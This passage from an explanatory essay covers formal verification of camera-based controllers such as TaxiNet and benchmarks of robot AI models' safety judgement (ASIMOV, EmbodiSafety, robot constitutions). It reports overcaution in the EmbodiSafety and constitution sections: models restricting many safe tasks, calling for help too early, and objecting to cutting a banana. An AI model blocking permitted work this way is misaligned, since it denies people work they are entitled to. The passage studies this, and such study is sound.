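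Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a subtler failure. From one part of the runway, in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The formula shows how this can happen. If the aircraft is 5 metres right of the centreline and the network follows a marking 3 metres further right, p̂ becomes −3. The aircraft then steers 2.2 degrees to the right, away from the real line. (These distances are only an illustration.)

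When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the side marking with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, when the marking was too dark to see. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) likewise reports better performance at night in the cases it examined. But from another starting point, the aircraft failed only at night, because darkness hid the centreline. Listing night as a hazard would therefore have been correct for only one of the two stretches of runway. Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to find the side-marking failure once.

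Their other test system, a wheeled indoor robot, planned a path straight through a wall. It planned a better path after the researchers changed the wall's colour to match that of another wall. A hazard list might well include walls, but it would be unlikely to specify their colour.

### A proof about generated images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a network that generates runway images. (Guy Katz, who worked on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) They trained this generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They also trained a second network to distinguish generated images from the simulator's, and trained the generator to make that harder.

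The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the line p, its heading error θ, and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂. The extra numbers let the picture vary when the aircraft's position and heading stay the same, for instance in where the dashes of the centreline fall. The researchers fed the generator's output straight into the controller:

(p, θ, z₁, z₂) → image → (p̂, θ̂) → φ

The combined network has four inputs with stated ranges instead of 128 pixels, so existing verification methods can handle it. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering angles that permitted inputs could produce in each. They then used reachability analysis, this time working forwards, to find every cell the aircraft could reach.

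They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also tracked every start with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, and the possible positions shrank to a small area near the centreline within 16 seconds. The proof was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, which probably have too little room to turn.

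These results hold only for images the generator can make. If no combination of its four inputs produces a picture of a fire engine parked across the runway, the proof doesn't cover that scene, but TaxiNet would still output a distance and a heading. The 10,000 images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. The shadows and the intersection that Boeing's version failed on would probably fall outside the proof too.

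The generator may also produce images that no camera would take, but these only make the proof stricter than it needs to be.

To judge how much was missing, Katz, Corso and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. Most matches were close, and the worst had the runway's edge line at a slightly different angle. But even a slightly different image can produce a different steering angle, so strictly the proof may not cover even the training images. The check also can't detect a scene that was missing from the training data.

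### Larger images

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, made the TaxiNet result more precise by following the aircraft through two steps at a time. This reduced the region where the aircraft could end up from 661 cells to 240. They acknowledge that safety on generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

Their harder problem was a car that uses a camera to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 safe, found collisions in 3,463 and could not decide the other 3,868. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions in 3,464. A rough calculation from the car's maximum braking suggests that no controller could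 prevent a collision from about 31 percent of the starting states, which would account for most of the failures.

Akinwande and colleagues also built an image model in which the extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. This is an improvement because engineers can then say which conditions a proof covers. They used the model to settle more than 80 percent of the cells for a colour version of the braking problem, although the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. They acknowledge that the model learned from simulated pictures and that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

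A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. In about ten hours on a graphics processor, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe for a small perception network whose distance estimates were off by an average of 38 centimetres. They proved only 10 cells safe for a larger network with an average error of 17 centimetres.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes a limit on how wrong the network's estimates can be and checks the worst error within that limit, so it needs no image model. This is simpler, but someone has to justify the limit, and an unexpected marking could produce a larger error.

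### Requests in ordinary language

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a free-form instruction, such as "put the mugs away", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers typically start with a model trained on a huge collection of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope the general training will help the model handle objects and words that never appeared in the recordings.

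TaxiNet at least has a clear requirement, to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. For a household robot, engineers have no definition of either the possible inputs or safe behaviour.

Forbidding dangerous commands doesn't work, because whether an action is dangerous can depend on the object involved and the robot's job. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. One photograph comes with two instructions, "Place paper under this" and "Place finger under this". Picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Putting a pan on a hot stove is fine, but putting a soft toy there is not.

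Listing every combination of actions, objects and circumstances is as impractical as listing every combination of road conditions, and a person would have to judge each entry. The list would also miss any circumstance that nobody thought to include, such as a peanut allergy.

The severity of the harm also depends on context. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop note that a robot spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than one spilling it in the home of someone who needs assistance. One of the open problems they list for the field is developing languages for writing safety requirements that depend on context.

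### The ASIMOV tests

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ASIMOV, a set of tests for whether models recognise such dangers. They took frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote several contexts for each picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each context. Other scenarios came from US hospital reports of injuries.

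People judged whether 1,140 of the instructions were undesirable, and a model's score is how often it agreed with them. Guessing would score about 50 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6 percent.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos, all based on hospital reports and each judged by five people. It also has 164 images, each with a statement of a robot's physical limits. The researchers discarded cases on which the judges disagreed too much, which makes the scores more reliable but also removes situations in which the right answer is unclear.

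The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 percent of the time on average. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect it, with a best score of 74 percent. They were also worse at recognising dangers in video than in text.

Timing was another weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury, and its answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human ones on average. That is a large margin, because a hand reaching for a hot pan at 1 metre per second moves 75 centimetres in that time.

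In a typical image test, the model was told that the robot couldn't lift more than 20 kilograms, and the user asked it to point to objects the robot could handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Giving them more time to reason helped, especially the smaller models, which matters because robots often need small, fast ones.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 similar examples, and it broke the limits less often than any other model they compared. But they produced those examples the same way as the test, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model would handle new kinds of limits.

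### Rules written in English

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether written rules, which they call a constitution, improve a model's judgement. They put the rules before each question, and the model has to determine whether an instruction violates them. They had a model write rules from the edited pictures. To improve a rule, the model generated a situation in which the rule would give the wrong result, then amended the rule. For example, a ban on injuring humans could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule is to minimise harm.

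| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% |

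The unamended list of 32 rules did worse than no rules at all. Amending it helped a lot, but a set of rules under a thousand characters long did slightly better than one of almost 300,000. The gains over having no rules are uncertain, because without rules the model was asked a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable.

Longer rules helped more clearly when the researchers deliberately compromised the model's judgement. In that condition, the longest set scored 80.9 percent and the "Good Person" text scored 61.3 percent. The paper's headline figure of 84.3 percent is the longest set's average over both conditions.

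Written rules resemble catalogue-and-mitigate, except that a model generates the missing cases, and they can fail in the same way. In a live demonstration, the model generated an objection to cutting a banana because it applied a rule about fragile items. The rules were partly meant to supply common sense, but Sermanet and colleagues conclude that they need common sense alongside them.

### From recognising a danger to handling it

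A robot often needs to do something other than obey or refuse an instruction. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six responses: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, go ahead with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios, a video generator illustrated them, and five experts reviewed the answers. Three other experts then judged a sample without seeing the answers, and their majority judgment matched the answers in more than 90 percent of cases.

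To get full credit, a model had to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next action. These are the results for the 1,092 tasks with a single image:

| Model | Right response | Risk also right | Action also right | Went ahead when it shouldn't | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
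| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.5% | 41.5% | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 79.0% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B (made for robots) | 37.6% | 31.9% | 19.6% | 51.1% | 26.1% |

The two strongest models rarely went ahead when they shouldn't have, but they put unnecessary restrictions on almost half of the safe tasks. When they chose the right response, they nearly always understood the risk. They lost many more points for choosing the wrong response than for misunderstanding the risk.

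Safety training on 40,000 examples greatly improved the small Qwen model on single images. But in the 540 tasks that showed events unfolding over time, the share of safe tasks that the model restricted rose from 47.4 to 71.9 percent, and it called for human help too early when the robot could have recovered. Waymo's experience in the San Francisco power cut shows what can happen when many machines ask for help at once.

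### From judgement to movement

In these tests, the models answer questions, point to objects in a picture or describe a next step, but none of them moves a robot. Suppose someone asks a robot to hand over scissors. A model that checks instructions would rightly approve the request, but whether the handover is safe depends on which way the blades point as the arm moves, which the instruction doesn't specify. Even if the robot judges everything correctly, it could still drop the scissors.

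A monitor like the X-62A's could limit the arm's speed and force regardless of the instruction. This would prevent many injuries, but no such limit can stop a robot from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

Zheng and colleagues argue that large general-purpose models shouldn't control a physical system directly. In their design, such a model turns camera images into an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships. Separate software reasons about this description and checks it against written requirements. Engineers could prove properties of that software that they couldn't prove of the large model. But the software can use only what the description contains. If the description has no entry for allergies, the software can't take them into account, so designers still have to anticipate which facts will matter.

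### Does broad training help with new situations?

The best argument for broad training is that nobody could have written most of this knowledge down for a robot. The general models that Jindal and colleagues tested weren't built to prevent household accidents, yet they recognised most of the dangers in scenarios drawn from a wide range of hospital reports. Knowledge also carried over from one kind of test to another. Sermanet and colleagues found that six rules derived only from pictures raised Gemini's agreement with people on the written injury scenarios from 89.7 to 94.7 percent, a gain of about eight answers on the set's 163 human-labelled instructions.

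The 2026 EmbodiSafety results support the same conclusion, since the leading general models did much better than all the models made for robots. Size probably explains part of the gap, because the robot models are small. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, scored 37.3 percent on single images, only slightly more than the best robot model's 35.8 percent.

The opposing argument is that broad training makes the unknowns harder to locate. Katz, Corso and colleagues could state exactly which stretch of runway their images came from, and a person could find and cover the side marking that misled TaxiNet. The developers of a general model usually can't say whether its training data included a situation like the one in front of the robot, so they have less idea where to expect trouble.

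Models wrote most of the test scenarios and generators drew them, so the tests leave out any danger that neither would produce, just as the TaxiNet proof leaves out the fire engine. The hospital reports partly fix this because they describe real accidents. But they come from a world with few household robots, and robots may cause kinds of injury that no hospital has recorded yet.

Both arguments could be right. Broad training probably reduces the number of situations a robot misjudges while making the remaining ones harder to predict. A better test would be to put robots with and without broad training into homes new to both, and count unsafe movements as well as completed tasks.
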